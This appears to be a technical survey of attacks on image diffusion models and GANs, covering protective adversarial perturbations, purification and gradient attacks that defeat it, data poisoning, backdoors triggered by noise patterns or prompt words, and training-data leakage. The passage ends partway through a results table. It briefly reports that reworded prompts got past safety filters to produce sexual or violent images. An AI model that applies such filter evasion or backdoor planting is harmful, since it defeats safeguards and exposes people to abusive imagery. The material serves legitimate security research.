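# Attacks on diffusion models and GANs: adversarial perturbations, poisoned training and leaked training data

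## How these image generators work and where they can be attacked

Diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are neural networks that train on large collections of images to produce new ones. GANs were introduced in 2014 and dominated the field for several years, but most text-to-image tools now use diffusion models or their close relatives. Attackers can alter the input to either kind of generator, corrupt its training data, or recover that data from the finished model. Much of the research is about whether a given weakness lies in the diffusion process itself or in a component that many generators share, such as an image encoder.

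### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model starts from a simple corruption. Take an image $x_0$, written as a list of pixel values, and mix it with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise $\epsilon$ of the same size:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $x_t$ goes from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps. Each step mixes in a small share $\beta_t$ of fresh noise, rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, and $a_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta)$ over all the steps so far. By step 1,000, the original image's coefficient in the mixture is about 0.006. This half of the process involves no learning, and since the formula gives $x_t$ directly for any $t$, training doesn't have to go through the steps in order.

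The learning happens in the denoiser, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ that takes in $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. Training repeats a short loop: draw an image, a random step and some random noise, form $x_t$, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2 .$$

A stricter derivation gives each step its own weight in this average. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights, which shifted the emphasis from nearly clean inputs to harder ones and produced better pictures. Attackers often use the same loss, which anyone with the model can compute for any image. A small change to a photograph can raise the loss, and an unusually low value suggests that the image was in the training set.

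To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise and works backward. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a scaled portion of it and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of fixed size $\sigma_t$ (none at the final step):

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Generating one image therefore takes 1,000 passes through the network. Later samplers skip steps, which somewhat reduces image quality (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*).

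It is not obvious why predicting noise should teach a network anything about images. The link is the score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy data, $\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$. It points in the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image most rapidly more probable. If $x_0$ is known, $x_t$ follows a Gaussian distribution around it, and the score of that distribution is $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-a_t}$. The denoiser does not know $x_0$. The same $x_t$ could have come from many images, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of $\epsilon$ over all of them, each counted according to its probability. Averaging the single-image scores in the same way gives the score of the whole noisy distribution, so the best possible denoiser $\epsilon^*$ satisfies

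$$\epsilon^*(x_t,t) = -\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\nabla \log p_t(x_t).$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves this along with several related identities. A trained denoiser only approximates the score, but sampling needs only that approximation, because the reversed noising process depends on the data only through the score. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed this dependence, and Song and colleagues therefore called the whole family "score-based generative models".

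### Latent diffusion, text prompts and flow matching

Running the diffusion process on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel-space models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor, and that generating 50,000 samples took about five days. To reduce this, they used an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a smaller array $z$, called the latent. The diffusion process runs on $z$ with the same loss as before, and the decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass. They tried shrinking each side of the image by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. With a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid.

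Stable Diffusion is the best-known latent diffusion model. Imagen, GLIDE and DeepFloyd IF are pixel-space models, with no encoder in front of the denoiser. The difference matters for security because an altered photograph reaches a latent model's denoiser only through the encoder. Developers can also train an autoencoder once and reuse it for many generators, which Rombach and colleagues counted as an advantage. Developers still do this, and all the models in the FLUX.2 family are built on one new autoencoder, according to *FLUX.2*, a report by the German technology news site heise.

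In Stable Diffusion, a separate text encoder called CLIP turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and "cross-attention" layers inside the denoiser let each region of the image draw on the vectors that match it best. The sampler then amplifies the prompt's influence through classifier-free guidance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the denoiser runs at each step once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler takes the empty-prompt prediction and adds the difference between the two, multiplied by a factor above 1. The survey also reports that Stable Diffusion has generated more than 12 billion images and that most attack research targets it, so published findings about "diffusion models" are often based on one latent design.

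Newer generators, among them Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models, use flow matching. The noisy image lies on a straight line between image and noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ along that line. Sampling follows the predicted velocity back from noise to image. Many of these lines cross, and the network must average over their conflicting directions, so the paths it produces are curved. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) starts from this problem. Lai and colleagues show that re-timing and rescaling turn the diffusion mixture into the flow-matching one, and that predictions of noise, score and velocity convert into one another. *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls such systems diffusion models for convenience. An attack written against the noise-prediction loss therefore has a direct counterpart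 in flow matching, though whether it works as well has to be tested. The compression stage also remains. Black Forest Labs (2025), which makes the FLUX models, describes FLUX.2 as a latent flow-matching architecture.

### Editing and personalization

A diffusion model can edit a photograph as well as generate one. The SDEdit method adds noise to the photograph up to some intermediate step and then denoises from there, usually under a new prompt. A little noise preserves the layout and most of the detail, while more noise lets the model change more. Some current editors don't add noise to the source image. *Paint-Anything* (2026), a system for controlling color, encodes the source image into a clean latent and gives it to the denoiser alongside the noisy latent of the new image. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) places the source image and the instruction in one sequence for a single flow-matching model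 that both generates and edits. These designs lack the random noise that might have masked a faint perturbation in the source image, but they still pass the image through an encoder.

Personalization changes the model itself. A user continues training a text-to-image model on a few pictures of a person, an object or an artist's style, commonly tying them to a rare word in the prompt. The training uses the usual noise-prediction loss. Some methods update the denoiser, while others update only a small set of added parameters or the vector that represents the new word. Prompts containing that word then produce new pictures of the same subject, which is why artists and people whose faces are online have become interested in disrupting the process.

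### GANs

GANs learn by what Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, calls an adversarial game. A generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into an image in a single pass. A discriminator $D$ receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs a probability that it is real. Training adjusts the two in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

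The discriminator improves at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator improves at producing images that the discriminator rates as real. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest between the two networks during training, not to an attacker.) Rombach and colleagues write that GANs produce good-looking high-resolution images quickly but are hard to train and tend to miss part of the variety in the data. They still borrowed from GANs by training their autoencoder partly against a discriminator that evaluates patches of the image.

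Image-to-image GANs for face editing put an encoder in front of the generator. The encoder compresses a photograph into a set of features, and the generator combines them with a requested attribute, such as blond hair or an older appearance, to build the altered face. Extra terms in the training loss reward the right attribute and penalize changes to the rest of the face. The whole edit takes one pass through the network, so an attacker can compute quickly and with little memory how each input pixel affects the output. The same calculation for a diffusion model takes far more time and memory because it runs through dozens or hundreds of denoising steps.

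### Where an attacker can reach the model

The most accessible point of attack is the input image. An attacker adds a perturbation within a budget, which caps the change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255, for example, allows a change of about 3 percent of the range from black to white. The attacker is very often the owner of the picture. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) cites Glaze and Mist, which artists use to perturb their work before posting it so that a model fails to edit or imitate it. The computation is the same whoever runs it, but the artist sees the result as a protective perturbation, while a company whose editing service fails on the image sees it as an adversarial attack. Purification removes the perturbation, which protects the model but leaves the artist's work open to editing and imitation.

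Attackers can also exploit the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which adding five random characters to the end of a prompt significantly changed the image, and others in which a reworded prompt got past safety filters and produced sexual or violent images.

Attackers can also target a model before it is trained, because developers collect much of the training data from public websites. Poisoning means inserting altered examples into that data to change what the trained model does. The attacker needs a way to get the examples into the training data but doesn't need access to the model.

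An attacker who controls the training or alters a finished model's weights can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the starting noise or a particular word in the prompt. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers can plant one by poisoning the training data, or by downloading a public model, tampering with it and uploading it again, a risk that Truong and colleagues tie to open platforms such as Hugging Face.

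Finally, the outputs can leak training data. Membership inference determines whether a given example was in the training set. This can do harm even if the attacker already has the image. For example, if the training set consists of scans from patients with one disease, membership can reveal a patient's diagnosis. Extraction recovers the training examples themselves, and it depends on memorization, a model's tendency to reproduce particular training images instead of generating new ones.

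How much an attacker can do at any of these points depends on their access to the model. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the parameters and code, a black-box attacker sees only the finished images, and a gray-box attacker can read the denoiser's intermediate outputs but not its parameters. Attacks on inputs also differ in the access they require. A gradient attack requires full access, because the attacker computes how each input value should change to raise a chosen loss, often the noise-prediction loss above, and repeats small steps in that direction, usually by projected gradient descent. A query attack needs only the model's outputs, which the attacker uses to adjust the input by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another,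 hoping that both share the weakness. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that disrupts a model on most of the images it is added to.

"Score-based" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Security researchers call a query attack "score-based" when the attacker reads numerical scores from the model, such as the probability an image classifier assigns to each label. Score-based generative models are named after the gradient of the log density, which is also called the score. From here on, "query attack" covers the security sense, and "score" on its own means the gradient.

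### How researchers measure success

For image quality the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, which compares two sets of images. A standard image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a list of features. The researcher then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set and takes

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

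A lower FID means the generated images are more like the reference images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Ho and colleagues reached 3.17 with their simplified loss and 13.51 with the stricter one. The model that scored 3.17 against the training images scored 5.24 against held-out test images. Because the score depends on the reference set, FIDs from different experiments are rarely comparable. Researchers working on protective perturbations instead count a large rise in the FID of the edited pictures as success.

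Membership tests give each image a score, with higher scores for images that look like training examples. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen training image scores higher than a randomly chosen image from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over easy and hard cases, it can hide how reliably a test identifies some people's images. Suppose one test identifies a tenth of the training images with certainty and guesses about the rest, while another produces scores on a bell curve that is shifted very slightly upward for training images. Both can have an AUC of 0.55, but they differ in their true positive rate at a low false positive rate. If each test may wrongly flag only 1 percent of outside images, the first still finds about 11 percent of the training images and the second fewer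 than 2 percent.

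## Gradient attacks on input images

Researchers first developed gradient attacks against image classifiers, where a faint change to an image can cause the classifier to mislabel it. A generator's output has no single correct label, so the attacker must decide what counts as failure and express it as a loss. Attacks on generators differ mainly in how they define failure.

### Early attacks on autoencoders and GANs

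In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked variational autoencoders and a variant trained partly against a GAN discriminator. They imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other the latent codes of pictures instead of the pictures. An attacker gives the sender a photograph of a kitten, the sender encodes it, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to send money to the attacker.

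They tried three losses. The first came from a classifier they trained on the codes, which let them reuse existing attacks on classifiers. The second compared the decoded image with the decoded version of a target image. The third, which usually worked best, measured the distance between the altered image's code and the target's. On photographs of house numbers, with a single picture of a zero as the target, about 85 of 100 altered images decoded to a convincing zero under the third loss, compared with about 5 of 100 under the second. On faces, most outputs resembled the chosen target face, and the second loss did somewhat better than the third.

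Some of these perturbations were easy to see. Kos and colleagues penalized the distance between the altered image and the original but set no hard limit on it. In a sample of twelve altered house numbers, two looked like zeros before decoding. Nearly all later experiments set a fixed limit on the distance.

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, used the same kind of attack to protect people in photographs. Their targets were image-to-image GANs, including two face editors. If $G(x)$ is the edit the network would normally produce from photograph $x$, they looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that pushes the output as far from it as possible:

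$$\max_{\delta}\;\|G(x+\delta)-G(x)\| \quad\text{with every pixel change at most } b.$$

They counted an edit as disrupted once the distance passed a threshold at which the distortion was plain to see. With a budget of 0.05, they disrupted every edit by StarGAN, which changes attributes such as hair color and age, but only 35 percent of those by GANimation, which changes expressions. Doubling the budget raised the second figure to 94 percent. (Budgets in this form depend on how a network scales its pixel values, so 0.05 doesn't convert directly into 255ths.)

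The owner of a photograph rarely knows which edit someone will request. A perturbation computed for the wrong facial expression disrupted 46 percent of GANimation's edits. When Ruiz and colleagues cycled through all the possible expressions during the computation, the share rose to 76 percent. They also tried to make StarGAN resist perturbations by training both of its networks on perturbed images. This reduced the average distortion by more than four fifths, but 88 percent of the edits were still distorted enough to count as disrupted.

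### Projected gradient descent

Nearly all of these attacks search for the perturbation by projected gradient descent or a close relative. Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every pixel value by a fixed step $s$ in the direction that helps, and then brings any value that has left the budget back to its edge:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_b\!\left(x^{(k)} + s\cdot\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\right)$$

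Here $\Pi_b$ is the projection that enforces the budget $b$. To lower a loss instead of raising it, the attacker subtracts the step.

With a budget of 16/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel with an original value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. If earlier iterations have brought it to 135 and the gradient there is +0.0004, the sign is positive, so the pixel moves to 137 and the projection returns it to 136. If the gradient were −0.0004, the pixel would move to 133, and the projection would leave it unchanged.

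The attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value. For small changes, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to that value. If no change may exceed $s$, the largest possible rise is $s\sum_i |g_i|$, which the attacker gets by moving every value by $s$ in the direction that raises the loss. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and their tiny contributions add up. In random noise of the same strength, about half the contributions are negative and largely cancel the rest, which is why experimenters use random noise as a baseline.

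### Two losses against latent diffusion models

The two obvious ways to apply this procedure to a latent diffusion model are to raise the denoiser's prediction error and to corrupt the latent code that the encoder produces.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, took the denoiser's error. Their method, AdvDM, starts from the idea that a protected painting should look improbable to the model, so that the model can't extract its style or content. Nobody can compute that probability directly, but the training loss is an upper bound on its negative logarithm. They therefore raised the training loss:

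$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy code of the altered image. Each iteration draws one random timestep and one random noise sample, computes the gradient for that draw and takes a step. Over many iterations the draws approximate the average. The derivation has a gap, since an upper bound can rise while the quantity beneath it stays where it was, so the case for the loss rests on the experiments.

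Those experiments mostly tested imitation by textual inversion, which personalizes a model by learning only a vector for a new word, here from groups of five pictures. In a test on 100 airplane photographs, the FID between generated and training pictures was 54 without protection. It barely changed at a budget of 2/255, but reached 117 at 4/255, 186 at 8/255 and 240 at 32/255. More iterations also improved protection. At 8/255, ten iterations took under 2 seconds per image and gave an FID of 123, while a thousand took nearly 3 minutes and gave 212.

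The encoder offers a simpler target because it involves no timesteps and no random noise. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) introduced PhotoGuard, whose encoder attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $z_{\text{target}}$ is the code of some other image, such as a plain gray one. To a person the photograph looks unchanged, but the denoiser receives something close to the code for gray. This is the loss on codes that Kos and colleagues had used, now with a fixed budget.

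Salman and colleagues edited photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example turning two men at a tennis match into two men at a wedding. For each original, they searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit, then reused that seed on a version protected with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Across 60 edits, the FID between the edited originals and the edited protected versions was 131 with the encoder attack and 83 with random noise of the same strength. Because the seeds were chosen for working well on the originals, any disturbance is likely to make the edits worse, so the effect of the attack is the difference between 131 and 83.

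A gray target works against the whole image, including its layout and subject. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, argued that this wastes the budget if the aim is to hide an artist's style. Glaze first uses a style-transfer model to repaint the artwork in a different style, say Van Gogh's, with the same content. It then pulls the features of the original toward those of the repainted copy:

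$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|^2 + \alpha\,\max(\text{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\,0)$$

Here $\Phi$ extracts the features, $\Omega(x,T)$ is a copy of $x$ in target style $T$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people, and $p$ is the budget on that measure, 0.05 in the main tests. Since $x$ and its copy share their content, their features differ mostly in style, so the perturbation mostly targets style.

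To test this, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on an artist's work and asked other artists to judge the imitations. For four working artists, raters called the protection successful in 94 percent of judgments, compared with 5 percent when the training pictures were unprotected. These results are more informative than an FID because they come from the people most affected by imitation. But the cloaks were made with the same feature extractor that the imitating model used.

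Some methods drop the target and push the code away from its original value, as EditShield does according to *DCT-Shield* (2025). Kos and colleagues had tried this and usually failed, because the distance between codes can grow without limit and their penalty did not constrain the search. A fixed perturbation budget removes this problem.

### Combining the losses

*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) combines both losses, raising the noise-prediction error, multiplied by a weight $w$, while pulling the code toward a target. Liang and Wu perturbed Van Gogh paintings within a budget of 17/255, then imitated them using textual inversion and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the denoiser and, in their setup, the text encoder. The FIDs between the imitations and the source paintings were as follows, with higher values meaning worse imitation.

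| Loss behind the perturbation | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean paintings) | 238 | 274 |
| Encoder only | 419 | 393 |
| Both, $w$ = 1,000 | 454 | 429 |
| Both, $w$ = 10,000 | 371 | 445 |
| Both, $w$ = 100,000 | 416 | 357 |
| Noise prediction only | 466 | 376 |

Combining the encoder loss with the noise-prediction loss worked best under DreamBooth, but the noise-prediction loss alone worked best under textual inversion. Liang and Wu plausibly attribute this to which parts of the model each method changes. Textual inversion leaves the denoiser unchanged, so a perturbation computed against it still matches the model. DreamBooth changes the denoiser but not the encoder, which favors the encoder loss. The figures are noisy, though. Under textual inversion, the FID falls and then rises again as $w$ grows, and each FID comes from about 50 generated images of a single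 painter's style.

The choice of target image also made a large difference. With the encoder loss alone and DreamBooth as the imitator, a black target gave an FID of only 326, while a high-contrast photograph of a building gave 498. This difference is larger than the one between the encoder loss and the best combination, so an apparent difference between losses can easily be due to the use of different target images.

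### Anticipating a model that will train on the altered images

DreamBooth raises a difficulty that editing doesn't. The model that eventually produces the unwanted pictures does not exist when the owner perturbs the photographs, because someone will make it by training on those very photographs. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote this as one optimization inside another:

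$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i L(\theta^*,x_i)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i L_{\text{DB}}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

$L_{\text{DB}}$ is DreamBooth's training loss, $\theta^*$ is the model trained on the altered photographs, and $L$ is that model's noise-prediction error on the clean photographs. The inner problem represents the person misusing the photographs, and the outer problem represents the person protecting them. Solving the two problems together exactly would mean rerunning about a thousand steps of fine-tuning for every small adjustment to $\delta$ and differentiating through all of them.

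Le and colleagues alternated between updating the perturbation and training the surrogate model used to compute it. In each round, they copied the current surrogate, fine-tuned the copy briefly on clean photographs of the person and used it to update the perturbation by projected gradient descent. They then trained the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photographs, so that it changed along with the perturbation, roughly as the real model would. An approximation that takes less computation is to fine-tune one surrogate on clean photographs, freeze it and compute the perturbation against it. However, that surrogate is never trained on perturbed images, whereas the real model will be trained on almost nothing else.

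The test used 50 people from each of two face collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, with four photographs per person, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a budget of 0.05. On VGGFace2, a face detector found no face in 7 percent of the pictures generated from unprotected photographs, compared with 56 percent with the frozen surrogate and 63 percent with the alternating method. Forty volunteers who looked at six pictures per model found 4.7 of good quality without protection and 0.4 with it. On CelebA-HQ, the detector failed on only 31 percent of pictures with the alternating method and 34 percent with the frozen surrogate. The extra realism of the surrogate therefore helped only on VGGFace2. Pulling the model's output toward a fixed target, which works well against encoders, gave almost no protection on either collection.

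### The cost of differentiating through denoising

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth attack one randomly drawn timestep at a time. A more direct approach is to alter the photograph so that the finished edit is wrong, as Ruiz and colleagues did with GANs. PhotoGuard's stronger version, the diffusion attack, does this by minimizing the distance between the whole editing pipeline's output and a gray image.

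Sampling feeds each step's output into the next, so the chain rule turns the gradient of the finished image into a product of matrices, one for every denoising step:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} = J_1 J_2 \cdots J_T$$

Computing the gradient normally requires keeping the intermediate values of every layer at every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. A graphics processor with 40 gigabytes was not enough for Salman and colleagues, so they differentiated through only a few steps. Even this truncated diffusion attack outperformed the encoder attack, with an FID of 168 against 131. It also removed the influence of the prompt. After the encoder attack, the two men at the tennis match came out distorted but still in wedding suits, while after the diffusion attack no suits appeared.

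A single pass through the denoiser is already expensive to differentiate. In *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) found a way to skip it. The noisy code is $z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x)+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$, so by the chain rule the gradient of AdvDM's loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \mathbb{E}\left[2\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\right)^{\!\top}(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon)\right].$$

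The middle factor is the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of how each output of the denoiser depends on each input. It is what requires all the stored values. Xue and colleagues replaced it with the identity matrix, absorbing the constants into a weight $\lambda(t)$:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(t)\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon)\right]$$

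To avoid backpropagating through the denoiser, the attacker runs it forward, subtracts the true noise from the denoiser's prediction, and passes the difference back through the encoder. The argument for this shortcut is that the encoder is the weak part anyway.

Deleting a matrix from a derivative sounds reckless, but the result is the gradient of something meaningful. Consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the noisy codes of this one image, $q(z_t\mid x)$, and the noisy codes of all images according to the model, $p_t(z_t)$:

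$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}[\log q(z_t\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p_t(z_t)]$$

The first term is constant, because $q$ is a Gaussian with a fixed spread and altering $x$ only moves its center. The gradient of the second term contains the score $\nabla\log p_t(z_t)$, which an ideal denoiser supplies as $-\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-a_t}$. Hence

$$\nabla_x\text{KL} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

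The noise $\epsilon$ averages to zero, so subtracting it from $\epsilon_\theta$ leaves the expectation unchanged and makes individual draws vary less. The result is the shortcut, apart from the weighting. Raising the divergence makes the image less typical of what the model has learned, which was the aim of AdvDM. The name "score distillation" comes from earlier work that used the same gradient to build 3D objects with an image model.

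The shortcut reduced memory use from about 16 gigabytes to 8 and time per image from about 65 seconds to 30, with little loss of protection. With a budget of 16/255, mild edits made by adding noise and denoising had an FID of 252 under AdvDM and 243 under the shortcut, compared with 62 for unprotected images. With the strongest edits, the two methods had nearly the same FID.

Xue and colleagues also tried the opposite, lowering the loss. The edits came out blurred, although one would expect a lower loss to help the model by making the image easier to denoise. Their intuition comes from an idealized case in which the model has learned the training images as isolated points, each smeared out by noise. Lowering the divergence then pulls the altered image toward an average of many training images, which is blurry. The perturbations also followed the edges already in the picture and were harder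 to notice.

How well blurring protects an image depends on the measure. For the mild edits, lowering the loss with the shortcut gave an FID of 206, compared with 342 for PhotoGuard's encoder attack. But when 53 people ranked several methods by strength of protection, with 5 points for first place, the blurring method averaged 4.3, PhotoGuard 3.2 and AdvDM 2.0. Encoder attacks tend to leave the target's pattern on the edited image, which probably raises the FID much more than blur does, even if blur spoils the image just as much for a viewer. Against textual inversion, the same researchers rated the loss-lowering methods among the weakest unless combined with the encoder loss.

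### Attacking classifiers that clean their inputs with diffusion

Purification uses a diffusion model as a defense. The defender adds noise to an incoming image, denoises it with the model to try to remove any perturbation, and then passes the result to a classifier. To fool the classifier, an attacker needs gradients through the entire purification process. These were hard to obtain, so such defenses initially looked very strong.

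Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, identified three obstacles. Memory use grows with the number of steps, as it did for PhotoGuard. The gradient passes through thousands of layers, where it can vanish or explode. Each run also adds fresh noise, so the gradient varies between runs.

They solved the memory problem by storing only the intermediate images $x'_t$ from the denoising run and rebuilding the calculation one step at a time, working backward from the end:

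$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{t+1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_t}\,\frac{\partial x'_t}{\partial x'_{t+1}}$$

Once a step has contributed its factor, the program discards that step's internal values, so memory use, apart from the stored images, stays constant regardless of the number of steps. This method handled 1,000 steps, while an earlier one that kept the whole calculation in memory could not reach 30.

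To counter weak gradients, the attack adds a second loss, which measures how far each partly denoised image $x'_t$ is from the noisy image $x_t$ at the same timestep of the noising process. Because this loss applies at many intermediate steps, part of the gradient signal no longer has to travel all the way back from the classifier. To handle the randomness, the attack averages over several runs and keeps modifying images that the classifier has already mislabeled, since a single error might be due to chance.

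On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a classifier protected by diffusion purification kept about 83 percent accuracy under query attacks and 70.6 percent under the best previous attack. Kang and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 46.9 percent. The accuracies they report for their attack on this type of purification are all whole multiples of 1/64, which suggests test samples of as few as 64 images. The standard error for 64 images is about 6 percentage points, too small to explain a drop of 24 points. The best defenses without diffusion scored about 65 percent in the same setting, so purification was ahead of them under the best previous attack but well behind under the new one.

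### From full access to ordinary use

In all these experiments, a successful gradient attack proves that a weakness exists, because one perturbation within the budget is enough, but a failed attack proves much less, because the search may have been poor. The history of purification illustrates this. The 46.9 percent that survived DiffAttack is only what remained after the best attack its inventors could devise, and a stronger attack might lower it.

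A successful attack proves a weakness only under the experiment's conditions, which usually favor the person perturbing the images. In their main tests, Le and colleagues knew which model the imitator would fine-tune, which rare word would stand for the person and which prompt would accompany the photographs. They also assumed that the imitator had no clean pictures, although many people already have unprotected photographs online. When two of the four training photographs were clean, the face detector's failure rate on VGGFace2 dropped from 63 percent to 29 percent. With three clean ones it was 8 percent, about the same as with no protection.

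Every method in this section needs the weights of the target model or of a close substitute. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that most powerful image editors are now available only through an interface that returns finished pictures. To protect a photograph from these editors, its owner has to rely on a transfer attack.

Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, rotating or filtering a photograph might remove the protection, and that it is not guaranteed to work on future models. They proposed a largely political remedy, in which companies that build image generators would offer a service for protecting photographs. The companies would also train each new model to fail on the perturbations that the service had already given out, in effect planting a backdoor in their own products.

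## Which part of the model gives way

In a latent diffusion model, a perturbed photograph passes through an encoder and then a denoiser. When the perturbation ruins an edit, either network may have failed, and the attack's loss doesn't show which. AdvDM, for example, raises the denoiser's error, but the easiest way to do that may be to make the encoder produce a bad latent code. The difference matters to anyone who relies on protective perturbations, because a perturbation that exploits an encoder may have no effect on a model without one.

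### Attacking the latent code directly

Xue and colleagues perturbed anime, artworks, landscapes and portraits with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, then compared the largest change in the code with the largest change in the pixels, after normalizing both. The code changed up to ten times as much as the pixels. One likely reason is that Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces the 192 values in each 8 by 8 patch of a color image to four numbers, which lets many tiny coordinated changes add up in each number.

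PhotoGuard's loss targets the code, so a large change there is expected. The AdvDM result is more informative, because AdvDM's loss measures only the denoiser's error, yet the code still changed a lot. Xue and colleagues also passed the perturbed images through the encoder and decoder, skipping the denoiser. The decoded pictures showed much of the damage that appeared in the edits: lurid distortions for AdvDM, the target's pattern for PhotoGuard and Mist, and blur for the version that lowers the loss. They judged this similarity by eye.

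Their most direct test bypassed the encoder by running projected gradient descent on the latent code of a clean image. The attack used the noise-prediction loss and a normalized budget of 0.5, nearly ten times their pixel budget, but the denoiser's noise predictions remained reasonable.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, found much the same with personalization. They modified Anti-DreamBooth to perturb codes instead of photographs and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. The altered codes decoded into images with odd changes of style, and the fine-tuned model generated very similar-looking pictures. It had learned the altered images quite accurately instead of breaking down.

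Both experiments used the noise-prediction loss, so they show that the denoiser resists attacks on that loss, but attacks on a different loss might still work. The experiments also suggest that repairing the encoder would undo much of the protection, and one of the purifiers in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) is an encoder fine-tuned to turn protected images into corrected codes.

### The same attack on models without an encoder

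Pixel-space models allow a cleaner comparison. Xue and Chen ran the noise-prediction attack on three latent models and three pixel-space models, then edited the perturbed images with SDEdit. The edited images had the following FIDs, where a large rise means the attack succeeded.

| Model | Type | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
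| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel-space | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel-space | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixel-space | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

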